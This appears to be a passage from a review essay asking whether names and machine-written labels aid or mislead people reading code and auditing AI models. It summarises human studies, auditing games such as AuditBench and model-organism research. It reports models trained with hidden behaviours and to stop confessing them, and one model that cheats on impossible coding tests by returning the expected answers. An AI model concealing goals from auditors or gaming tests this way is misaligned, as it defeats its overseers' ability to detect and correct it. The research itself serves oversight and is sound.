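Three people who used the model each reported a buffer overflow, a common kind of security flaw, that didn't exist. The model had suggested the flaw to each of them in a different function, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. Nobody working without the model reported a flaw that didn't exist. But the total number of explanations with mistakes was the same, ten with the model and ten without.

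Participants who more often asked the model to look for flaws also tended to understand less, though this might be because people who were already stuck were more likely to ask. Auditors also search for flaws, and a label such as "deception" could lead them to look for one that doesn't exist.

Many experts rated the model's features as useful even though their own performance had barely changed. But when *ALT4Decompile* (2025) asked 12 reverse engineers to compare decompiled code, professionals rated machine-made readability improvements lower than less experienced people did.

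Participants in Basque and colleagues' study used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models would probably make fewer false suggestions, but people might also check the suggestions less.

### Original names and single letters

Names chosen by human programmers can also mislead. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to work out what six Java functions from popular libraries did. The researchers hid the functions' names and, for each function, showed some developers the original variable names from the start and others only the letters a, b, c and so on. After the second group answered and said how sure they were, the researchers revealed the original names in two steps. The table shows how long the developers took to answer.

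| What the function does | Names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| Finds the first match for any of several phrases | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| Extracts the text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| Repeats a text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| Replaces individual characters | 4.5–10 minutes, two of four wrong | 8–12 minutes, all right |
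| Shortens a text by replacing its middle | One of four wrong, one gave up after 21 minutes | Similar times, all right |

Names saved a lot of time on the first three functions, and the differences were statistically significant. On the last two, people who had the names from the start did worse.

The function that replaces characters has inputs called "searchChars" and "replaceChars". If these are "ab" and "xy", it changes every *a* to *x* and every *b* to *y*, so "abcba" becomes "xycyx". The names make it look as if the function replaces the phrase "ab" with the phrase "xy", which would give "xycba". Three of the four developers who had the names from the start thought it clearly replaced phrases and that they only needed to verify this. Only one of them changed his mind, after reading the code more closely.

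With so few people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of two wrong answers. But a small survey in Avidan (2016), *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, also suggests the names are misleading. Eight of nine developers who saw only the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs, made the same mistake.

The developers who started with letters saw the misleading names later and still got the function right. Perhaps the names did harm only when people saw them before studying the code. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, but as an easy precaution, auditors could read some activating examples before they look at a label.

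Avidan and Feitelson also noticed that, with the phrase-finding function, people became more confident as names appeared, even when they kept the same answer. Of all the findings in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that names raise confidence without improving accuracy. But the researchers give no figures, and asking people whether their confidence had improved may have encouraged them to say yes. The greater confidence may also have been justified. Developers who worked out the text-repeating function without its names were hesitant (one was 60% sure and another 80%), and a name that confirmed a correct answer would have improved their calibration.

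### Descriptive names and finding defects

In Schankin, Berger and colleagues' *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (2018), 88 Java developers, mostly students, looked for defects in 27-line pieces of code. The code had either short names, such as "result", or longer, more descriptive ones, such as "convertedInput". With descriptive names, people found defects in what the code did about 14% faster, or roughly 30 seconds sooner. The effect was small and only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and the names made no difference to the number of failed attempts.

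The gain disappeared when people looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which they could find without understanding the code. It also disappeared among the less experienced half of the developers, who took 238 seconds with short names and 226 with descriptive ones. The more experienced half took 208 seconds with short names and 160 with descriptive ones. Schankin and colleagues suggest that descriptive names help experienced programmers recall relevant knowledge, but they did not test whether the two halves differed reliably.

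Basque and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with novices gaining more than experts. This may be because a summary can supply knowledge that a novice lacks, whereas a name is useful mainly to someone who already knows what it refers to. If so, a label such as "power-seeking" would help a newcomer less than an auditor who knows how that behaviour usually looks in a transcript.

Schankin and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed much harm from names. The names were accurate, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or ten minutes to find a defect, which would have removed anyone badly misled. Both versions of the code also used real words, so the experiment compared more informative names with less informative ones. In the earlier experiment reported in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, professional developers found defects faster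 when names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations.

### Whether programmers notice what they don't understand

The largest of these experiments that measured confidence found no sign that names inflate it. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) had 128 programmers read up to twelve functions, describe what each one did and rate their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. The names in the functions were single letters, abbreviations or full words. Full words led to the best descriptions, though often not significantly better than abbreviations did, and the statistical results for confidence followed the same pattern as those for accuracy. Informative names therefore seem to have made the programmers both more confident and more accurate. However, Lawrie and colleagues used only names chosen to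 be informative, so the result doesn't show how a wrong name affects confidence. A five-point rating also can't measure overconfidence directly.

Experience may be a separate cause of overconfidence. According to Schankin and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Lawrie's team found that programmers with more work experience were more confident in their descriptions but no more accurate.

Two recent studies suggest that programmers often know when their understanding is poor. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who built software with a coding agent understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot, and they generally rated their understanding lower too. People's ratings correlated with their scores on questions about the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) also found that developers' ratings of their understanding matched its measurements.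 Neither study varied the names in the code. People could also still be overconfident, because ratings can correlate with scores even when all the ratings are too high.

Misleading names may be an exception to this self-knowledge, because they give people a plausible interpretation and no feeling of confusion. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) identifies names as a major cause of misleading code and describes a measure of how deceptive code is, based on the gap between how well people think they understand it and how well they do. Applying this measure to features could identify the labels that auditors most need to distrust.

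### Checking a name against the code

A programmer who doubts a name can usually check it by reading the code, because the code determines what the program does. A line that calls "e" proves that "e" is a function, whatever its name. An auditor has no equivalent line to read. They can look at more activating examples, but these are only a sample. They can also change the feature's strength and watch what the model does, but a change in behaviour may have several explanations. Nearly half of the people who saw DIRTY's swapped names missed an error they could have found in one line, so auditors may well miss more.

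But auditors also have more to gain from names than programmers do. Programmers can still see the loops, calculations and function calls in code with placeholders, and Yang and colleagues' participants could often answer without help from DIRTY. An auditor learns nothing about a feature from its number and has to read its examples. Labels might therefore improve auditors' accuracy, even though guessed names had no clear effect on programmers' accuracy.

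The programmers also had little searching to do. They read either a single function or a program with 26 functions, whereas auditors may need to find a few relevant features among millions. The experienced users who praised feature labels valued them largely for speeding up this search, but none of these experiments tested how well names help people find the right part of a very large program.

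## Experiments with people using explanations of AI models

Some experiments come closer to auditing by giving people information about an AI model and asking them to judge the model or predict what it will do. No published experiment appears to have varied the feature labels people saw while they looked for a flaw in a model. This may be partly because researchers often measure interpretability tools by how much they help auditing agents, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes as a prominent practice.

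Researchers have mostly asked people who evaluate labels whether the labels fit. In a test of *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for labelling the units of image models, three paid raters per unit judged how well the label matched the ten images that most activated the unit, and on average they agreed with the labels. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) had people rate descriptions such as "words related to retail and stores" from 1 to 5. In both studies the raters saw the label alongside the examples, which may have made the label seem to fit better. Neither study tested whether the labels helped people perform a task.

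### Trait scores for people designing a chatbot

The closest thing to a direct test is an MIT experiment reported in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). Eighty Americans, recruited online, wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and then chatted with it for ten minutes. Before the chat, 42 saw a chart of how strongly their instructions activated 16 named traits inside the model, such as "empathetic", "toxic" and "sycophantic" (too eager to please). The other 38 saw the traits and their definitions, but no scores.

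To find a trait's direction, the researchers had a small Llama model answer the same questions under two kinds of instructions, some telling it to show the trait and some telling it to show the opposite. They averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction *b*. The score for a participant's instructions is how far the activation at their last token, *a*, extends along that direction:

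*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

In this study, the researchers started with a trait's name and looked for a direction to match it. SAE features are named after they are found, so their names can more easily be wrong. Some of the trait scores were still poor. When Karny and colleagues tested them on instructions written to express each trait at five levels, the level accounted for at least 73% of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up).

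People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more, with an average rating of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group (*p* = 0.042). They rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again. But both groups revised their instructions about equally often, ended up with similar chatbots and were about equally satisfied with them. People who saw the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

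The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak, although higher trust with no practical benefit is roughly what critics of labels would expect. The group that saw the chart had already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it (*p* = 0.19), and the *change* in trust during the experiment did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44). The final trust rating was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance. If the chart had no effect on anything and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real chance is probably lower because the questions overlap, but one significant result out of ten is still easy to get by luck.

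The experiment also can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake. Participants predicted their chatbot's traits only before they saw the chart, so nobody knows whether the chart would have improved their predictions. Their predictions were poor for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, and people generally expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. But Karny and colleagues compared the predictions with the scores, not with what the chatbots did, so an error in a score could make an accurate prediction look wrong.

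The main limitation for feature labels is that both groups read the trait names, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding scores to them. A test of labels would add names to activity that people can already see. Trust in a chatbot also differs from confidence in a verdict. The question about predicting unintended behaviour is a closer match, and the chart did not raise those ratings, but an experiment with 80 people would often miss a small effect.

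Some useful warnings may also not show up in the averages. One participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave both low priority and wrote, "Then the bot presented false information."

### Words read directly from a model's layers

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows a model's internal states as words without using a labelling model. The tool uses the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the final layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers to show which tokens an intermediate state is closest to. At layer 20 of one model, for example, the state at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower was closest to "France", with "Paris" third. Users can drag this state into a sentence about the Colosseum and see the model's prediction change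 from "Rome" to "Paris".

The researchers randomly gave 61 people with no AI background either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Participants then answered 13 questions about how language models work and rated how well they could explain nine related topics.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 57% | 67% |
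| Self-rated ability to explain, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, median out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users felt they understood at least as much as the other group did, but they got fewer answers right. Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages for display. On that scale, PatchLens users rated themselves about 5 points above their scores, while the other group rated themselves about 10 points below theirs. A rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that someone expects to get half the questions right, so these gaps don't show that one group was overconfident and the other underconfident.

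The difference in scores could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The Transformer Explainer group had started out more interested in AI, and one question used a term that only their tool taught. The difference in mental demand was more reliable (*p* = 0.009). Reading familiar words may have felt easier than studying a diagram but taught people less, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that. It also had no group without a tool, and its questions were about language models in general, so nobody had to say what a particular internal state meant.

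An earlier workshop gives some idea of how people react when they do have to interpret an explanation. Thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens in a programming notebook. One of them gave a model a list that paired male and female words, such as "king" with "queen", and ended it with "pilot". The logit lens showed "steward" ranking high in the middle layers before the model settled on another word. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", even though the result could easily pass for evidence of a hidden stereotype. Another student called the technique "only a partial view". A suggestive word did not make these students overconfident, but they were giving feedback on a method and did not have to reach a verdict.

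### Guessing what a game-playing program wants

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the programs' decisions. For each explanation, participants chose which of the four goals they thought the program had and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

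Every participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The table combines "confident" with "very confident" and "unconfident" with "very unconfident".

| Explanation | Right overall | Right when unconfident | Right when neutral | Right when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
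| Text and chart of the points it expects | 35% | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| Text describing its next action | 29% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Heat map of what influenced it on screen | 23% | 18% | 25% | 24% |

With the videos, people were right more often when they felt more confident. With the description of the next action, their confidence probably didn't indicate whether they were right. Accuracy fell slightly as confidence rose, which Towers and colleagues call the opposite relationship, but the fall is too small to support that. It comes mostly from the extremes, where people got five of nine "very unconfident" answers right and only ten of 48 "very confident" ones. Between the extremes, accuracy hardly changed.

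People still chose "confident" or "very confident" for 220 of their 400 answers about the described actions, although their accuracy on those answers was barely better than guessing. They also rated their understanding of these explanations at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as for the videos (3.56), even though the videos had led to nearly twice as many right answers. This result suggests that a short, clear sentence about a model can make people feel they understand the model when they have learned almost nothing about its purpose.

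The wording may not be the cause, because one action reveals less about a goal than a video does. The explanation that combined text with a chart also used words, and people rated their understanding of it lowest, at 3.01. Towers and colleagues suggest that it was the most technical of the four. Most feature labels are more like the plain description of an action, since they are easy to read and leave out a lot. But everyone in the experiment received explanations, so the results can't show how confident people would have been without them.

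### Following a model's advice

A label might also affect what people decide. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether each of a list of named concepts is present and then work out an answer from those estimates alone. Its blackjack model, for example, estimated the player's card total and identified the dealer's first card, then recommended a move. A feature label, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that the thing it names affects the model's answer.

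In one study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an accurate model or a less accurate one. People who saw only the advice chose the right move 84.6% of the time with the accurate model and 78.1% with the less accurate one. Those who also saw the named concepts scored 91.0% and 81.4%. This is modest evidence that named concepts help. The overall improvement was just significant (*p* = 0.042) in a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement, and a two-tailed test would double the *p*-value. Each group also had only about 13 people.

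Some participants could also change the concepts and see how the advice changed, but this didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing the concepts could lead to too much trust, because people agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they had changed a concept and on 77% of the others. That comparison exaggerates the effect because it counts agreement with any answer the model gave, and the model gives more answers when people keep changing the concepts. Agreement with the model's *first* answer was 77% in both cases. People who disagreed with the model may have changed its concepts until its advice matched their own choice.

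Trusting a model too little was as much of a problem as trusting it too much. The accurate model had chosen the right move 99% of the time in tests without people, so most players would have done better by always following it.

The researchers also asked 12 dermatology doctors and trainees to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a model that was correct on about 70% of them. When the doctors didn't change the concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues again interpret as too much trust. A doctor who was always right would have agreed about 70% of the time, so these doctors must have shared some of the model's mistakes. But some images are hard for everyone, so they might have made the same mistakes without the model. The experiment didn't test this, because no doctors worked alone.

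#### When the advice is wrong

A larger experiment separated the benefit of explanations from their cost. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, because they made students rely on the advice more in both cases. If the advice is right with probability *p*, the overall effect in percentage points is

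4.3*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is above about 52%. With advice that was right 80% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 2.5 points, while still making it harder for people to catch the errors. Feature labels could work the same way. An auditor might reach more correct verdicts on average because of labels and yet do worse on the models whose labels are misleading.

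Explanations can also improve calibration. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study in which explanations written by a language model did not clearly make physicians more accurate, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right. The article suggests that explanations may help people who know enough to evaluate them. It is unclear whether auditors do, because they may know a lot about language models but have no independent knowledge of what a particular feature does.

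People also have to read an explanation for it to help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, an online study of AI advice, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. Auditors will probably read a feature's label, but they may skip the examples that activate the feature.

### Looking for a planted flaw

Of the experiments with human participants, the one in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) had the task most like an audit. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, examined models that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one for use. The researchers had made some of the models rely on an irrelevant signal by adding it to the training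 images. Across their experiments, the signals were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

The researchers warned only some participants about possible signals of this kind. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, a set of influential training images, or the output of TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on each of several named concepts. The table gives the median ratings.

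| | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the named concepts gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can't rely on these explanations to find a flaw they don't already suspect.

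The warning may instead have made people stricter about every model without making them better at telling the sound one from the flawed one. When people saw named concepts, their median rating was one point higher for the sound model than for the flawed one, with or without a warning, and the warning lowered both medians by a point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but named concepts may have helped a little even without a warning.

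TCAV tests only concepts that someone has chosen in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues left the irrelevant signal off the list of concepts, the results for the flawed and sound models looked alike. An SAE doesn't need such a list, so it could find a feature for the signal even if nobody had thought to test for it. An auditor would still have to recognise that feature among thousands of others, which is easier for someone who knows what to look for.

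#### When the alarming word is missing

Feature names can also make people miss a flaw in a model. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 experts different explanations of a model that people did not trust once they could see how it worked. Two of the explanations misled the experts into trusting the model, even though the researchers had told them that the explanations showed only correlations. The experts' trust depended mainly on whether the explanation included race and gender.

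Alarming labels are therefore not the only risk. A page of bland ones could persuade an auditor that a flawed model is safe.

### Explanations with no content

If the mere presence of an explanation raises people's trust, then an explanation that contains no information should raise it too. Psychologists had already found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether empty explanations have a similar effect on trust in an app that recommended food. They compared real explanations, empty ones and none, and found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. The three groups had only 30 people in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between real and empty explanations, and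 its result is tentative but worth following up.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received AI predictions with bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. People mostly followed their own intuition, and those who got bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those who got none. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also reports that explanations, some of them random, did not increase trust. They lowered trust in a system that was right 97% of the time and did not change trust in one that was right 3% of the time, which people distrusted with or without explanations.

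In that experiment, people could see when the system made a mistake. Auditors usually can't, because nobody tells them whether their verdicts were right, so they may depend more on how sensible a label sounds. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Machine-written labels usually sound sensible even when they are wrong, so they don't give auditors the same reason for doubt.

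More recent work still finds that explanations can raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three kinds of explanation for a system that searches for good settings, and total trust scores rose above their baseline with all three. Five of the six components of trust rose with explanations written as rules, but only one rose with explanations in ordinary language, so ordinary language showed no special advantage in raising trust. The study compared ratings from before and after people saw the explanations, so some of the increase may have come from people growing used to the system.

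False content may be more dangerous than empty content. In an experiment with 589 people, Maes and co-authors (2025) found that deceptive explanations written by AI were more persuasive than honest ones. A labelling model's confabulations can be as specific and fluent as deliberate lies, even though they aren't meant to deceive. People's trust is also an unreliable check on quality. When participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared pairs of AI answers, the ones they trusted more were not always better.

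### Reading features without labels

The value of labels also depends on how well people do without them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer, a tool for examining a model that sorts news articles by topic. For each of the SAE's 6,144 features, the tool shows short activating examples and the model's predictions and error rate on the articles where the feature is active, but no written label.

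Five PhD students who work on interpretability or related topics spent 30 minutes exploring the model with the tool. They liked it overall, but often wanted to read the whole article because the extract didn't show what the feature was responding to. Some features made no sense to them, and others did not activate as expected when they tried their own text. One student said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Three wanted to search for features by the words that activate them.

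A label on every feature would have made searching easier. It would also have put a tidy phrase next to the features that made no sense, which might have left the students with fewer doubts about them. The pilot can't show whether this would have happened, because nobody used a version with labels. The students also had no planted flaw to find, so there was no way to score their conclusions.

Working without labels is slow as well. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what two features of an image model responded to. They looked at five images for each feature and then predicted its activity on others. The features were simple, one for bare tree branches and the other for bodies of water. Even so, the tasks took 25 minutes on average, and some people gave only vague answers or none. Experienced auditors would be faster and wouldn't need to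 do both tasks for every feature, but they could still examine only a small share of the features in a large SAE.

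## Audits of models whose behaviour is known

Most measurements of whether labels help to find flaws come from auditing agents, which are language models that question another model and report what they think is wrong with it. Researchers use these agents because they can read far more labels than a person can and can repeat the same audit hundreds of times. On average, labels have helped the agents little, although in at least one case they led an agent to a flaw it usually missed.

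### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and check that the model's behaviour shows it. An auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is then examines the model and tries to identify it. To measure a tool's effect, the researchers run the game with and without the tool and compare how often the auditor is right.

Sheshadri and colleagues, summarising auditing games with human players, note that three of four teams found an objective planted in one model. The teams had several kinds of tool, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of labels. Human games are also hard to repeat, because auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer, whereas an AI agent can start every game afresh.

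### AuditBench

Each of the 56 models in AuditBench combines one of 14 hidden behaviours with one of four training methods. To plant a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama model either on example conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. The milder version used conversations with the confessions removed, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

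The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chatted with the target model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write up to 100 varied opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. It used no internals. The SAE tool showed the agent labels for the features that were most active while the target processed 50 fixed questions. Software had already removed labels about grammar, as well as places in the text where the active features had no common theme. Even so, SAEs gave little benefit with any of the four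 training methods.

This scoring can't measure whether labels cause false alarms. Every model had a flaw, the agent knew it was looking for one, and nine wrong guesses did not lower its score if the tenth was right. An agent that added every alarming label to its list would score no worse than one that chose carefully, unless it ran out of guesses.

#### When labels led to the flaw

One of the models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with SAE labels. Labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems led it to question the model about AI policy until the bias became clear.

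If labels made no difference, a gain this large would turn up in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. They had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune the filters on the SAE tool, so the tool may suit this model unusually well. The account of how the agent reached its answer is better evidence that the labels helped. But other tools helped more. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with an activation oracle and in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

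#### When accurate labels did not help

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected and presenting it as a full solution. The SAE tool found a feature closely related to this flaw, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to find the flaw.

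Both labels named a topic, so the difference is probably due to how easily questions on each topic expose the flaw. An auditor can find a bias against AI laws by asking a few questions about them, but can find the programming flaw only by thinking to set a problem that can't be solved, and the label doesn't mention unsolvable problems.

#### From evidence to a verdict

A tool can provide good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it. One is that agents often neglect a useful tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered a simple version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it.

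Tools can also distract agents. In one condition, agents could read summaries of 50 conversations in which Petri, an automated testing program, had probed the model. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. The summaries helped agents find some behaviours, but agents found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits, down from 60. Honesty steering, which alters a model's activations to make it more truthful, was more harmful. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

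The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known flaw is easier than working out an unknown flaw from the evidence. This is true even when the evidence is in plain English. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm as conversations went on, but agents took this for flattery. Anyone who already knows the flaw will therefore tend to overrate how much a label reveals. For example, the label about competitive programming looks like a strong clue only to a reader who knows about the cheating.

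### How the training method affects the result

Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

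Some of the models may have shown their behaviour more often than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. Interpretability tools still detected the habit much more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to detect when the researchers had mixed examples of it into the model's original training, the method that most resembles how a real flaw would develop.

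The researchers then trained more models on the first models' outputs. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of tests on these copies, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. If natural flaws are more like the hard cases, success with planted flaws will overstate how well the tools work in practice.

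Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested labels under more favourable conditions by adapting them to medicine. They trained 163 medical models, each to have one of three biases. A labelling model rewrote the SAE labels using hospital notes, and the researchers dropped labels that failed a basic accuracy test. An agent saw ten of a model's answers, questioned the model and described the bias it suspected. A judge then scored the description from 1 to 5.

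SAE labels and two other tools all helped agents find a bias towards giving Asian patients lower doses, but adding tools tended to hinder them when the bias was towards treating young patients aggressively. The race bias was already the easiest to find without tools, because it often showed in the models' written reasoning. When the models gave a biased answer, their reasoning openly relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, but on the patient's age only 9% of the time.

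### What a model reads and what it uses

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools can show which concepts affect a model's decisions. They used 720 small models that each made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, one model might recommend a car only if it dated from 2010 or earlier. Every case listed ten properties, and the rule used one to four of them.

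A language model saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second language model used that rule to predict the other 90 decisions. The researchers also scored how well the proposed rule named the right properties, using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table covers the 240 models that had no training in explaining their decisions.

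| Information besides the ten decisions | Decisions predicted correctly | F1 for naming the properties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |

Gradient attribution estimates how much the answer would change if the model's representation of a property changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related method, and both score each property without needing machine-written labels.

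In a closer analysis of the car models, the gradient methods scored a property in the rule higher than one outside it at least 79% of the time. For scores based on SAE features, the figure was about 50%, no better than guessing. A feature for colour can be active because the description mentions colour, even if colour doesn't affect the recommendation. The labels didn't help even when Zhong and colleagues selected the SAE features by their estimated effect on the answer.

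These were simple rules in small models. Wang and colleagues found that the training had made such models worse at ordinary conversation. When they retrained 80 of them more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. Some of the tools' failures may therefore be due to damage from the training.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, a method for testing explanations of behaviour that arises naturally. Software collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and flags odd behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. The agent traced the error to the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error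 appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Another language model, the predictor, read the conversation and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult a tool up to five times. Each request to the SAE tool could cover up to 32 tokens, and the tool listed the 15 most active features at each token with their Neuronpedia labels.

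The table gives the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, across 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| With SAE labels | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |
| With an activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
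| With NLA descriptions | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |

No tool helped any predictor, and both labels and descriptions made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers varied the number of requests and tokens, and had the more capable Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's instructions overnight, but neither change produced a gain. The tools also did not help with a second, smaller target model.

#### Changed answers without better answers

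The predictors did take the tools into account. When Opus 4.8 had SAE labels, it reversed its answer on 13% of true claims and 8% of false ones. In about three-quarters of those reversals, it switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. This made it wrong more often when the edit had an effect and less often when it didn't.

The measures from the perception experiments make the pattern clearer. A claim that the predictor accepted is a hit if it is true and a false alarm if it is false. The row for labels is calculated from the reversal rates.

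| Information | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity, *d*′ | Criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 73% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| With SAE labels | 66% | 23% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| With NLA descriptions | 63% | 19% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Labels and descriptions barely changed how well Opus distinguished true claims from false ones, but they made it more likely to reject both. In the experiment with scattered dots, matching words had made people more likely to say yes. Opus shifted the other way, perhaps because causal links so rarely appeared in the tool outputs.

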